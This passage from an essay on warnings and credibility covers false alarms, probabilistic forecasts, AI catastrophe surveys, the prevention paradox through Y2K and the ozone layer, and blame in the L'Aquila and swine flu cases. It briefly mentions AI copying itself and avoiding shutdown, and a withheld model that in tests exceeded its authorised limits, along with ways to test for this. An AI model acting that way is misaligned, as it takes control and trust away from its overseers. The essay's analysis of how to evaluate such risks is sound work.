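The effect of false alarms on credibility depends on why they happened as well as how many there were. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from a warning research centre at University College London, Mackie (2023) writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond as well to the next warning. She distinguishes such cases from repeated false alarms. She also compares a well-constructed warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down. None of the models above includes the effect of explaining a false alarm, so they probably overstate how much credibility a warner loses when they can explain one.

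Listeners can also affect the track record they use to judge an expert. *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who advises a series of people, who try harder when the expert's reputation is better. A bad result may then reflect weak effort instead of bad advice, and someone who only counts results would blame the expert in both cases.

A real warner therefore has to measure K in her own audience, because she can't calculate it from her false-alarm ratio. Once she knows K, the formulas show her what to do.

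### When silence costs credibility

A warner's silence can also lose credibility. Researchers who study automated alarms distinguish *compliance* (acting when the alarm sounds) from *reliance* (carrying on as normal when it doesn't). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* credits the distinction to Meyer. False alarms mainly threaten compliance, while missed warnings mainly threaten reliance.

The counting listener can judge silence by the same formula. After 100 correct silences and no misses, she puts the chance of danger on a quiet day at 1/102, just under 1%. If she takes precautions only at 1% or more, she takes none. One miss raises the figure to 2/103, or 1.9%. She now takes precautions whether or not anyone has warned her, and she needs 98 more quiet days without harm before she stops. A neighbour who acts only at 10% doesn't change his behaviour. So misses first affect the listeners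 who have most to fear, whereas the first to stop responding after false alarms are those who find it most burdensome to respond.

This calculation credits the source with 100 correct silences, which most people never notice. Someone who remembered only the miss would put the chance of danger on a day without a warning at two in three.

If a miss takes M from the value of later warnings, the best threshold becomes

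p* = (C + K) / (L + K + M)

In the two-day example, if a miss also halved tomorrow's response, the threshold for warning would fall only from 5.7% to 5.4%. The evaluator has no reason to warn about the 3% report unless M, the future value lost through a miss, is above 93, and tomorrow's warning is worth only 9.9. The prospect of an honest miss therefore gives her little reason to warn about unlikely dangers, at least when she has few warnings ahead of her.

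A miss may affect a warner's credibility differently if people discover that she had a report and withheld it to protect her reputation. An ordinary miss suggests that her evidence was poor, but a concealed one raises Sobel's question about her motives, and people may doubt everything she says for years. A warner who raises her threshold to protect her credibility should be able to defend that threshold in public after a miss.

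In some settings, a warning system is useful mainly because people are reassured when it issues no warning. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) studies crises such as bank runs, where frightened people can bring down a sound institution. If an authority promptly issues an alert whenever disaster is on its way, it becomes rational to wait for the alert and follow it rather than panic beforehand. This works only as long as people believe that the alert would have come. A government institute that tests every leading AI model but warns about only a few may come to have the same role, even unintentionally, because companies can read its silence about a model as clearance to use it.

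## Does stating a probability protect a warner's credibility?

Instead of saying only that a danger may come, a warner can say how likely it is. The argument that such a *probabilistic warning* protects her credibility is short:

1. If she warns of a 2% risk and nothing happens, the outcome does not refute the warning.
2. Listeners can see this.
3. So they will not discount what she says next.

Suppose a warner has warned of nine separate dangers and none has arrived. If she gave each a 2% chance and her estimates were accurate, the probability that none would arrive was 0.98 to the ninth power, or 0.83, so her record is what we'd expect. If she gave each a 50% chance, that probability was only 0.002, so she has almost certainly been exaggerating.

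| True risk each time | Probability of 9 non-events | Probability of 100 non-events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.00003 |
| 50% | 0.002 | Practically zero |

The protection eventually wears off. If the risk is 2% each time, the probability of 149 warnings with no event is just under 5%, and listeners could reasonably suspect that the true risk is lower. The nine non-events also do not show that she was right, since they would have been even more likely if the risk were 0.2%. Nine outcomes are too few to test a claim of 2% well, which is partly why hers has not been refuted.

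The arithmetic assumes the nine dangers are independent. If all nine warnings are based on the same belief about how AI models behave, they are closer to one test than to nine.

### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a game about icy roads to test whether listeners reason this way. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the game in full. Students at the University of Washington played the role of a company that kept a town's roads clear. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spread salt, which cost $1,000. If they didn't salt the roads and it froze, they paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%.

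Most players also got advice from a computer. It recommended salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the advised groups also saw the probability of frost. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Computer's threshold | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Trust, advice alone | Trust, with probability | Compliance, advice alone | Compliance, with probability |
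|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 38 | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 2 | 29 | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 6 | 18 | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 11 | 8 | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Players rated their trust from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice had no influence, because players took the advised action no more often than people who never saw the advice would have.

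Overall, trust was lowest where false alarms were most common. Compliance was highest at the middle thresholds and vanished at 40%, perhaps because the computer missed most of the frosts at that threshold. The effects were modest. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed weather warnings.

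Adding the probability helped more than reducing false alarms did. With the threshold at 20%, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected loss from $1,050 a night to $991, almost halfway to the best achievable figure of $920. Trust also rose, but the increase was only marginally significant. Raising the threshold to 30% to reduce false alarms, the kind of remedy that Roulston and Smith's model supports, made no significant difference to compliance, trust or losses.

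This is good evidence that people like and use probabilities, but not that a probability protects the source's credibility after repeated false alarms. If it did, trust should have fallen less among players who saw one. When the threshold dropped from 20% to 10%, which added nine false alarms, trust fell by 0.13 among players who saw only the advice and by 0.45 among those who also saw the probability. Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the probability protected trust.

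The number might also have failed to help because it let players see that the computer's advice was bad, since a 12% chance of frost is too low to justify recommending salt. Stating a probability protects a warner's credibility if her threshold for warning suits her audience, but if the threshold is too low, it lets them see that.

Bolton and Katok tested more directly whether stating a probability protects credibility. Their players spent 100 rounds choosing between paying a fixed cost and risking a larger loss. Some saw only the probability of the loss, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw both. When the forecast meant that players should depart from the choice that was best on average, those who saw only the probability did so about 90% of the time, compared with about 65% for those who saw only the recommendation.

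Bolton and Katok found a cry-wolf effect both among players who saw a probability and among those who saw only a recommendation. They estimate that each earlier wrong forecast lowered the odds of following such a forecast by about 5% when players saw a probability and 9% when they saw only a recommendation, other things being equal. Showing the probability therefore slowed the loss of credibility but did not stop it. In a second study, they explained to players how they had derived the recommendation, but this was no substitute for showing the probability.

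Reviews of the research broadly support stating probabilities. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, a continually updated review, concludes that ordinary people can use well-presented probabilities and generally make better decisions with them. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcanoes, argues that compliance falls most when people take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. However, the evidence comes from a narrow range of topics and regions. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, found that most reviews of risk communication concern health and that North American and European studies dominate.

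### When people believe the number and ignore it

The probabilities in the salting game ranged from 8% to 51%, far above those in most warnings of catastrophe. LeClerc ran another version with a rarer danger, a drop to 0°F (−18°C) or below. Protection required a special salt that cost $2,000, and the penalty for not having it in such cold was $12,000, so the salt was worth buying at a probability of about 17% or more. The table shows what share of the 286 players bought it on one night when such a drop became a serious possibility.

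| What players saw | 10% chance of the plunge | 17% | 24% | 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected temperature only | 28% | 38% | 74% | 83% |
| Temperature and probability | 15% | 17% | 18% | 29% |
| Temperature and odds compared with a normal winter night | 41% | 65% | 91% | 91% |

Players who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts most and made the best decisions on ordinary nights. But when the chance of the plunge was 31%, nearly twice the level at which the special salt was worth buying, most of them didn't buy it. Players who saw a forecast of 2°F without a probability were far more cautious. Each cell of the table covers only about 24 people, each making one decision, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance.

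A warner who states a low probability may therefore remain credible but still be ignored. If players ignore a 31% chance of a penalty six times the cost of the salt, officials may well ignore a 2% chance of something far worse.

Comparing the odds with those on a normal night got many more people to act, although 41% of them bought the special salt when it wasn't worth the money. The comparison also requires knowing the normal rate. LeClerc had about a hundred years of winter temperatures from two cities in Washington State, but nobody has a record of how often AI causes catastrophes.

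### Keeping score

Stating a probability also lets other people eventually check it. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as she says they will, so that it rains on about 20% of the days when she gives a 20% chance of rain. The *Brier score* measures her errors. It is the average squared difference between the probabilities she stated and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

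In a small example, it rains on four of the first five days and one of the last five.

| Forecast for the first five days | Forecast for the last five | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

Someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated here, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Forecasters also get a better Brier score for telling wet days from dry ones, which is why the forecaster in the top row does best.

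Testing a warner on rare dangers takes far more forecasts than this. Suppose she gives 100 dangers a 2% chance each, and those probabilities are correct. A rival says 0% every time. If two of the dangers arrive, which is the expected number, she scores 0.0196 and he scores 0.0200, where lower is better. If only one arrives they tie, and if none does he wins. There is a 40% chance that she fails to beat him, and with 500 dangers the chance is about 7%.

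The questions also have to be clear enough to settle. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that organizers of forecasting tournaments write unambiguous, measurable questions, and that real problems are messier. If a warner gives a 2% chance of "an AI disaster" without defining the term, nobody can score the forecast.

### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9%. They disagreed most about AI, where the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Few participants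 changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Waiting until 2100 would probably do little to show which group was right. If no catastrophe has happened by then, that outcome was only 1.25 times as likely under the sceptics' forecast as under the worried group's. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then give the sceptics a 56% chance of having been right. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the worried group's forecast, but it would come too late to be useful.

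The institute's more recent surveys tie the risk to the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey from May and June, the median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
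| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Published estimates therefore differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about progress and partly because they use different definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, found that they gave each of the 24 AI risks they considered a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, so that 5% and the 0.08% are answers to different questions.

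A median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Warners can't build a track record on the catastrophe itself, so they have to be judged on their forecasts of smaller events. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Other forecasts will resolve much sooner. The median expert expected the FBI to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid.

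The first results from the 2022 tournament suggest that such substitutes have limited value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The experts, who were the more worried group, did better on these benchmarks, though one burst of progress probably explains all four results. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

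People's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so listeners can't just adopt the catastrophe estimate of whoever best predicted benchmark results. The people most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, and we can't tell from an outcome that both sides expected which side is right about 2100.

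The useful intermediate questions are those on which the two sides disagree. The participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed, for example, about whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worried group gives this a 60% chance and the sceptics 10%. A positive finding would favour the worried group by six to one, which is far stronger evidence than a century without a catastrophe would be for the sceptics. The two sides could still disagree about the risk, since a model might have these abilities and never do serious harm.

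### Are the numbers only guesses?

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and the author of *Prophecy*, a book about prediction and power, thinks people take these numbers far too seriously. The Irish Times interviewed her in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI would kill everyone by 2030 above 10%. She said that predictions are guesses, not facts, and that what people want influences what they expect. In her book she compares the tournament's 2.1% with another group's estimate of a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill most of humanity by 2200. She writes that forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them.

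The two figures concern different events and dates, but she could cite better evidence. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely extinction was, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. People with settled opinions wouldn't be swayed so much by the answer format. Experts may be swayed less, though nobody seems to have tested how much less.

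The choice of experts matters too. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

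The usual reply to Véliz is that a warning without a number still involves a guess. "AI could cause a catastrophe" fits both a 0.12% chance and a 20% chance, and Bolton and Katok cite research showing that people differ widely in how they interpret words for probability. Listeners who hear "could" will supply their own figures, which their wishes can influence just as easily. Véliz herself makes a judgement of this kind when she says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

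A published figure also lets other people see when its author has changed her mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) could report that both groups had, within nine months, raised their expectations of AI's impact, because it had their earlier answers. If a forecaster had said only "could" both times, readers would not have seen that her view had changed.

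People whose estimates differ widely can still agree on some decisions. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, both the sceptics at 0.12% and the worried group at 20% should support it. If it is worth taking only above 5%, they will disagree, and the gap between their estimates shows that neither side can expect to persuade the other without more evidence. For this purpose, giving a range such as "between 0.1% and 20%" is more honest than giving 30.5%, which implies a precision that nobody has.

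Véliz also objects that forecasts of doom frighten people, who may then become paralysed or hand power to those who promise to keep them safe. Stating the uncertainty more carefully doesn't answer this objection, because a 10% chance of extinction would be frightening even if everyone understood how unsure the forecaster was.

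## The prevention paradox: when a heeded warning looks unnecessary

The *prevention paradox* is that a warning can look unnecessary because it worked. A company that hears of a weakness in its software, repairs it and is never attacked can easily conclude that it didn't need the repair. Someone who judges a warner by her record will usually count it against her when the danger never arrives, which is unfair if people prevented the danger by listening to her.

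### Two ideas with one name

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" in 1981 for a different observation, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person who takes part. Suppose that ten million drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a crash this year, and that seat belts would halve it. If everyone wears one, about 500 lives will be saved, but each driver's chance of being saved is only 1 in 20,000. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes such a policy as brilliant for the population but only marginally useful to any individual.

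In Rose's paradox, the benefit to each driver really is small, so a driver who says that her seat belt will probably never save her life is right. In the newer sense, which some writers call the *preparedness paradox*, the benefit may be enormous, but people overlook it because they never see the harm that was prevented. For example, a council may be making a terrible mistake if it stops maintaining its flood barrier because the town hasn't flooded since the barrier went up.

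### Why a hit can look like a false alarm

Finley's forecasts had no effect on the tornadoes, so anyone could later sort his hits from his false alarms. A warning about software or AI can change the outcome:

| | Nobody acts | People act effectively |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | Harm | No harm |
| **The danger was not real** | No harm | No harm |

When the response to a warning is effective, no harm follows, whether the warning was a hit or a false alarm. How much the absence of harm counts against the warning therefore depends on how effective the response was. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 50% likely to be real, and that a real one would do harm 80% of the time if nobody acted. If nobody acts and no harm follows, the listener should lower the 50% estimate to about 17%. If people respond in a way that is certain to prevent the harm, the estimate should stay at 50%.

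| Response | Chance of no harm if the danger was real | Chance that the danger was real, given no harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Prevents half the cases of harm | 60% | 38% |
| Prevents 90% of them | 92% | 48% |
| Prevents all of them | 100% | 50% |

If the response was nearly perfect, the listener should hardly change her mind about the warning. But her estimate doesn't rise above 50% in any row, so a quiet outcome is never evidence that the warning was right.

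### What a warner has to show

The argument that a warning was sound although nothing happened has three premises:

1. Without action, harm was likely.
2. People took action.
3. The action was effective.
4. So the absence of harm does not count against the warning.

The first premise needs evidence of what happens without protection, such as a test of an unrepaired machine, a similar place that ignored the warning, or a well-tested model of how the harm occurs. Records of spending and repairs can establish the second. The third requires a comparison between those who did a lot and those who did little, or proof that the repairs removed faults that would have done damage. Defenders of a warning often have excellent evidence for the second premise and assume the other two, although heavy spending on precautions proves only that people were worried.

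### The Year 2000 bug

Early programmers often stored years as two digits, because computer memory was expensive. In 2000 many of their programs would read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1965 was minus 65 years old. In the late 1990s people warned of problems ranging from incorrect bills to the failure of power, banking and air traffic control. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost of preparing at between $300 billion and $500 billion, though he says the evidence for this is poor. When 2000 came, very little seemed to go wrong.

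Engineers had tested the first premise by turning clocks forward. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish utility set a nuclear reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's work on the bug, so he has an interest in defending that work, but these tests are good evidence because they show what unrepaired systems would have done.

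They are weaker evidence of how common such faults were, because tests that find nothing seldom make the news. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a fault. Forecasters had also badly overestimated how many chips built into other equipment would fail. They had expected 2% to 3%, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

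Some failures still happened, a few of them serious. More than 150 pregnant women in Britain received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome because a laboratory system miscalculated their dates of birth. A faulty repair, rather than the bug itself, stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. The Senate committee couldn't fully verify its long list of failures, but most of them were minor, such as the shutdown of 800 slot machines in Delaware. The failures prove that the bug was real, but the speed of most repairs suggests that many organisations could have waited to fix their systems until they failed.

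The economist John Quiggin had argued for this approach before 2000. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, calls it "fix on failure" and would have combined it with vigorous repairs to critical systems. He concludes that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted, and his main evidence is the places that did little. English-speaking countries considered Italy the least prepared of the wealthy nations. Its official committee first met in February 1999, and Italians mostly repaired only critical systems. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small firms around the world that had done nothing.

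Italy is an imperfect comparison because it also spent money. Thomas quotes estimates that spending in 1999 came to $195 per telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy. These figures leave out earlier years, when the Americans did much of their work, so the real gap was probably wider. Late starters also paid less for the same repairs. In 1996 consultants expected to charge a dollar or two to fix each line of code, but automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired systems in the countries where they operated, and that many latecomers had staff ready to run equipment by hand.

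Quiggin replies that if Italy did well by copying others cheaply, Australia should have done the same. This is a fair criticism of Australia's spending, but not every country could have waited for others to develop the tools. Nobody knows how Italy would have fared if no large company had made repairs.

Quiggin also argues that trouble should have appeared early. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and one consultancy had predicted that 35% of failures would occur that year. No critical system was reported to have failed, so he expected none to fail in 2000. However, many large companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, so the repairs may also partly explain why 1999 was quiet.

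The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The Senate committee judged that the estimated $100 billion Americans spent was justified, and Thomas calls the episode a near miss. But he accepts that consultants and suppliers, among others, exaggerated the threat, and that computer systems depended on one another less than people had feared. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some problems, though he considers those problems relatively minor. The evidence supports a warning to check critical systems, because all three premises hold up fairly well in that case, but not the warnings that ordinary life would collapse or the demand that every small business inspect everything it owned.

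Better evaluation might have narrowed the disagreement over Y2K. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on preparations, but its official report afterwards was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin writes in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### Why the ozone layer is easier to judge

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs. The worst harm never happened, but few people now call the warning a false alarm.

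For the ozone layer, however, scientists can calculate what would have happened. They know how chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, and they can check their models against the losses that occurred before the cuts took effect. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published a simulation in which nobody regulated the gases and production grew by 3% a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost about two-thirds of the ozone it had in 1980. This is strong evidence for the first premise, and falling levels of CFCs since the treaty support the third.

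The 3% is an economic assumption, and manufacturers might have switched to other gases without a treaty. But it is a single, visible assumption, and a critic can replace it with a lower number. Nobody could have built a comparable model of the Year 2000 bug, because nobody knew what all the computers did or how they depended on each other. According to the Senate committee, even the US Department of Defense didn't know how many critical systems it had before the repairs began.

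### Can the paradox excuse any failed warning?

If people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, whoever gave it can say that it worked. Quiggin complains that people who wanted comprehensive Y2K repairs knew they could always credit the repairs if nothing happened. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that supporters of the repairs have treated the lack of disruption as evidence that the money was well spent. The lack of disruption alone does not show this, because there would also have been little disruption if there had been little to repair.

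The three premises separate a good defence from the tiger story. The man acted, but he has no evidence that tigers were coming, and the streets where nobody snaps their fingers have no tigers either. A warner who can't support the first and third premises shouldn't get credit for averting a disaster. If the evidence is too poor to tell, she may not deserve a false alarm on her record either, and an honest scorer would leave the case open.

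The claim that harm was averted because people heeded the warnings becomes harder to believe over a long record without harm, because real responses sometimes fail. Suppose that ten dangers are certain to do harm unless people act, and that each response has an independent 80% chance of working. The chance that all ten pass without harm is 11%. Someone who claims to have averted ten disasters without a failure therefore needs either evidence that the responses were nearly perfect or a better explanation for the absence of harm.

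### Collecting the evidence in advance

People who issue a warning can say beforehand what they expect to happen if nobody acts. On 8 November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body that campaigned for Y2K repairs, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. This was in effect a prediction of trouble in places that had done too little, and its failure counts against the severe warnings far more than the lack of trouble in London does. The prediction would have been a better test if the taskforce had said how many power cuts or cancelled flights it expected.

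Engineers can keep comparison groups without endangering anyone. They could have left an unrepaired copy of a hospital's system running into 2000, disconnected from the patients. They could also have chosen some unimportant systems at random and repaired them only if they broke. Random choice matters because the firms that skipped repairs in 1999 may have been the ones that needed them least.

Organisations also need to record *near misses*, failures that would have done harm but for luck or a last safeguard. The Year 2000 record of near misses is poor. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they had already fixed. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, as saying that many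 people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about theirs.

### A model that nobody gets to use

The same methods could help people judge whether a decision to withhold an AI model was necessary if no disaster follows. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

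The second premise is easy to establish here. The third is partly easy, since customers can't misuse a model they don't have, but a rival may release one that is just as dangerous. The first is the hardest, because a model that exceeds its instructions in a test might do nothing worse in ordinary use than delete the wrong file, or it might break into another company's systems.

OpenAI could publish a forecast of what an ordinary release would have led to, such as the number of unauthorised intrusions in the first month. It could also give the withheld model and a released one the same tasks in a sealed network and count how often each exceeded its permissions. A log of near misses would record what the model attempted before something stopped it.

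These methods would make the first premise easier to assess but wouldn't settle it. If the model completed 300 test tasks without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that would be 10,000 incidents daily. A high rate in the tests would also be hard to interpret, because real customers have supervisors and defences that the test network may lack.

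Releasing a withheld model later doesn't show whether the warning was necessary, because the delay gives the developer time to repair the model and everyone else time to prepare for it. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and eventually released it. If a late release goes well, supporters can credit the delay, while critics can say that the model was harmless all along. To find out who is right, researchers would need to test the original version, so the developer should keep a copy.

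## Who is blamed for a false alarm and who for a miss

The calculations so far have set the alert threshold by the harm that each error does to everyone. The person who decides whether to warn usually bears little of that harm, but she may be blamed for an error and could face a hostile inquiry, lose her job or even go to prison. If the blame is out of proportion to the harm, a warner who protects herself will choose the wrong threshold for everyone else, even if she is honest and reads the evidence correctly.

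### The private threshold

A warner who cares only about blame does best to warn when the probability of danger is above

blame for a false alarm / (blame for a false alarm + blame for a miss)

The earlier rule applies here with blame in place of harm. Suppose two officials take over the evaluator's 1,000 reports, 20 of them dangerous, and a miss still does society 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The first official would get as much blame for a false alarm as for a miss. The second works for a ministry where a disaster has just happened, and she would get 1,000 times as much blame for a miss as for a false alarm.

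| Whose threshold | Warns above | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | 1% | 18 | 2 | 384 | 604 |
| First official's | 50% | 1 | 19 | 0 | 1,935 |
| Second official's | 0.1% | 20 | 0 | 878 | 884 |

The first official warns far too little and the second too much. The second does less damage in this example only because misses are so harmful. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first official's errors would do society 194 units of harm and the second's 879.

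Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the error. Everybody hears a false alarm, but a miss counts against an official only if someone traces the harm back to a warning she could have given. If a miss would bring her 100 times as much blame as a false alarm, but only one miss in 100 is traced to her, her expected blame is the same for both errors and she will behave like the first official.

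### The L'Aquila trial

Small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months in early 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. The authorities reported him to the police for spreading alarm after he warned of an earthquake near Sulmona that didn't come. On 31 March a government commission on major risks met in L'Aquila. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, a claim seismologists reject. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

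In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had argued that the defendants assessed the risk carelessly and reassured residents who would otherwise have slept outdoors, but many scientists abroad thought that the court had punished the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that decision a year later.

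Giuliani had got into trouble for a false alarm, and the seven were convicted for what amounted to a miss. Before the earthquake, Italian officials could see mainly the risk of being blamed for a false alarm, but after the convictions in October 2012 the risk of being blamed for a miss was much larger. Several leaders of the commission resigned in protest at the convictions. Three months later, after a moderate earthquake in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, the authorities passed on a notice that more shocks were possible, and thousands of people spent the night outdoors. No large earthquake came. The notice is consistent with officials having come to fear a miss more than a false alarm, but one case is weak evidence of that.

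### Two influenza alarms

In February 1976 a new strain of swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole American population. He argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg explain in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that his superiors found the proposal hard to refuse because it was in writing, and whoever turned it down would be blamed if a pandemic came.

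More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when the government stopped the programme. The vaccine had caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 recipients. Fear of being blamed for a miss had helped to produce the programme, but the pandemic never came, and the new administration removed Sencer early in 1977 over the false alarm.

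Neustadt and Fineberg objected less to the alarm than to how officials combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to use it. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread. When another swine influenza appeared in 2009, American officials treated making and using the vaccine as separate decisions.

In June 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the swine flu outbreak a pandemic. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than many people had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. Politicians at the Council of Europe accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and the medical journal BMJ reported that some WHO advisers had taken money from drug companies. In 2011, the official review, chaired by Fineberg, found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the WHO for keeping the names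 of its emergency advisers secret. A year later, when most people had already decided whether the WHO had raised a false alarm, researchers estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people, some 15 times the confirmed number.

Nobody at the WHO was punished as Sencer had been, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, won a second term in 2012. The 2009 dispute may still have made the organisation more cautious. In 2014 it waited more than four months after Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak before declaring an international emergency. In internal emails obtained by the Associated Press, officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. A false alarm would have had these effects even without the 2009 dispute, so the evidence that the dispute caused the delay is weak.

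### What people who warn about AI stand to gain and lose

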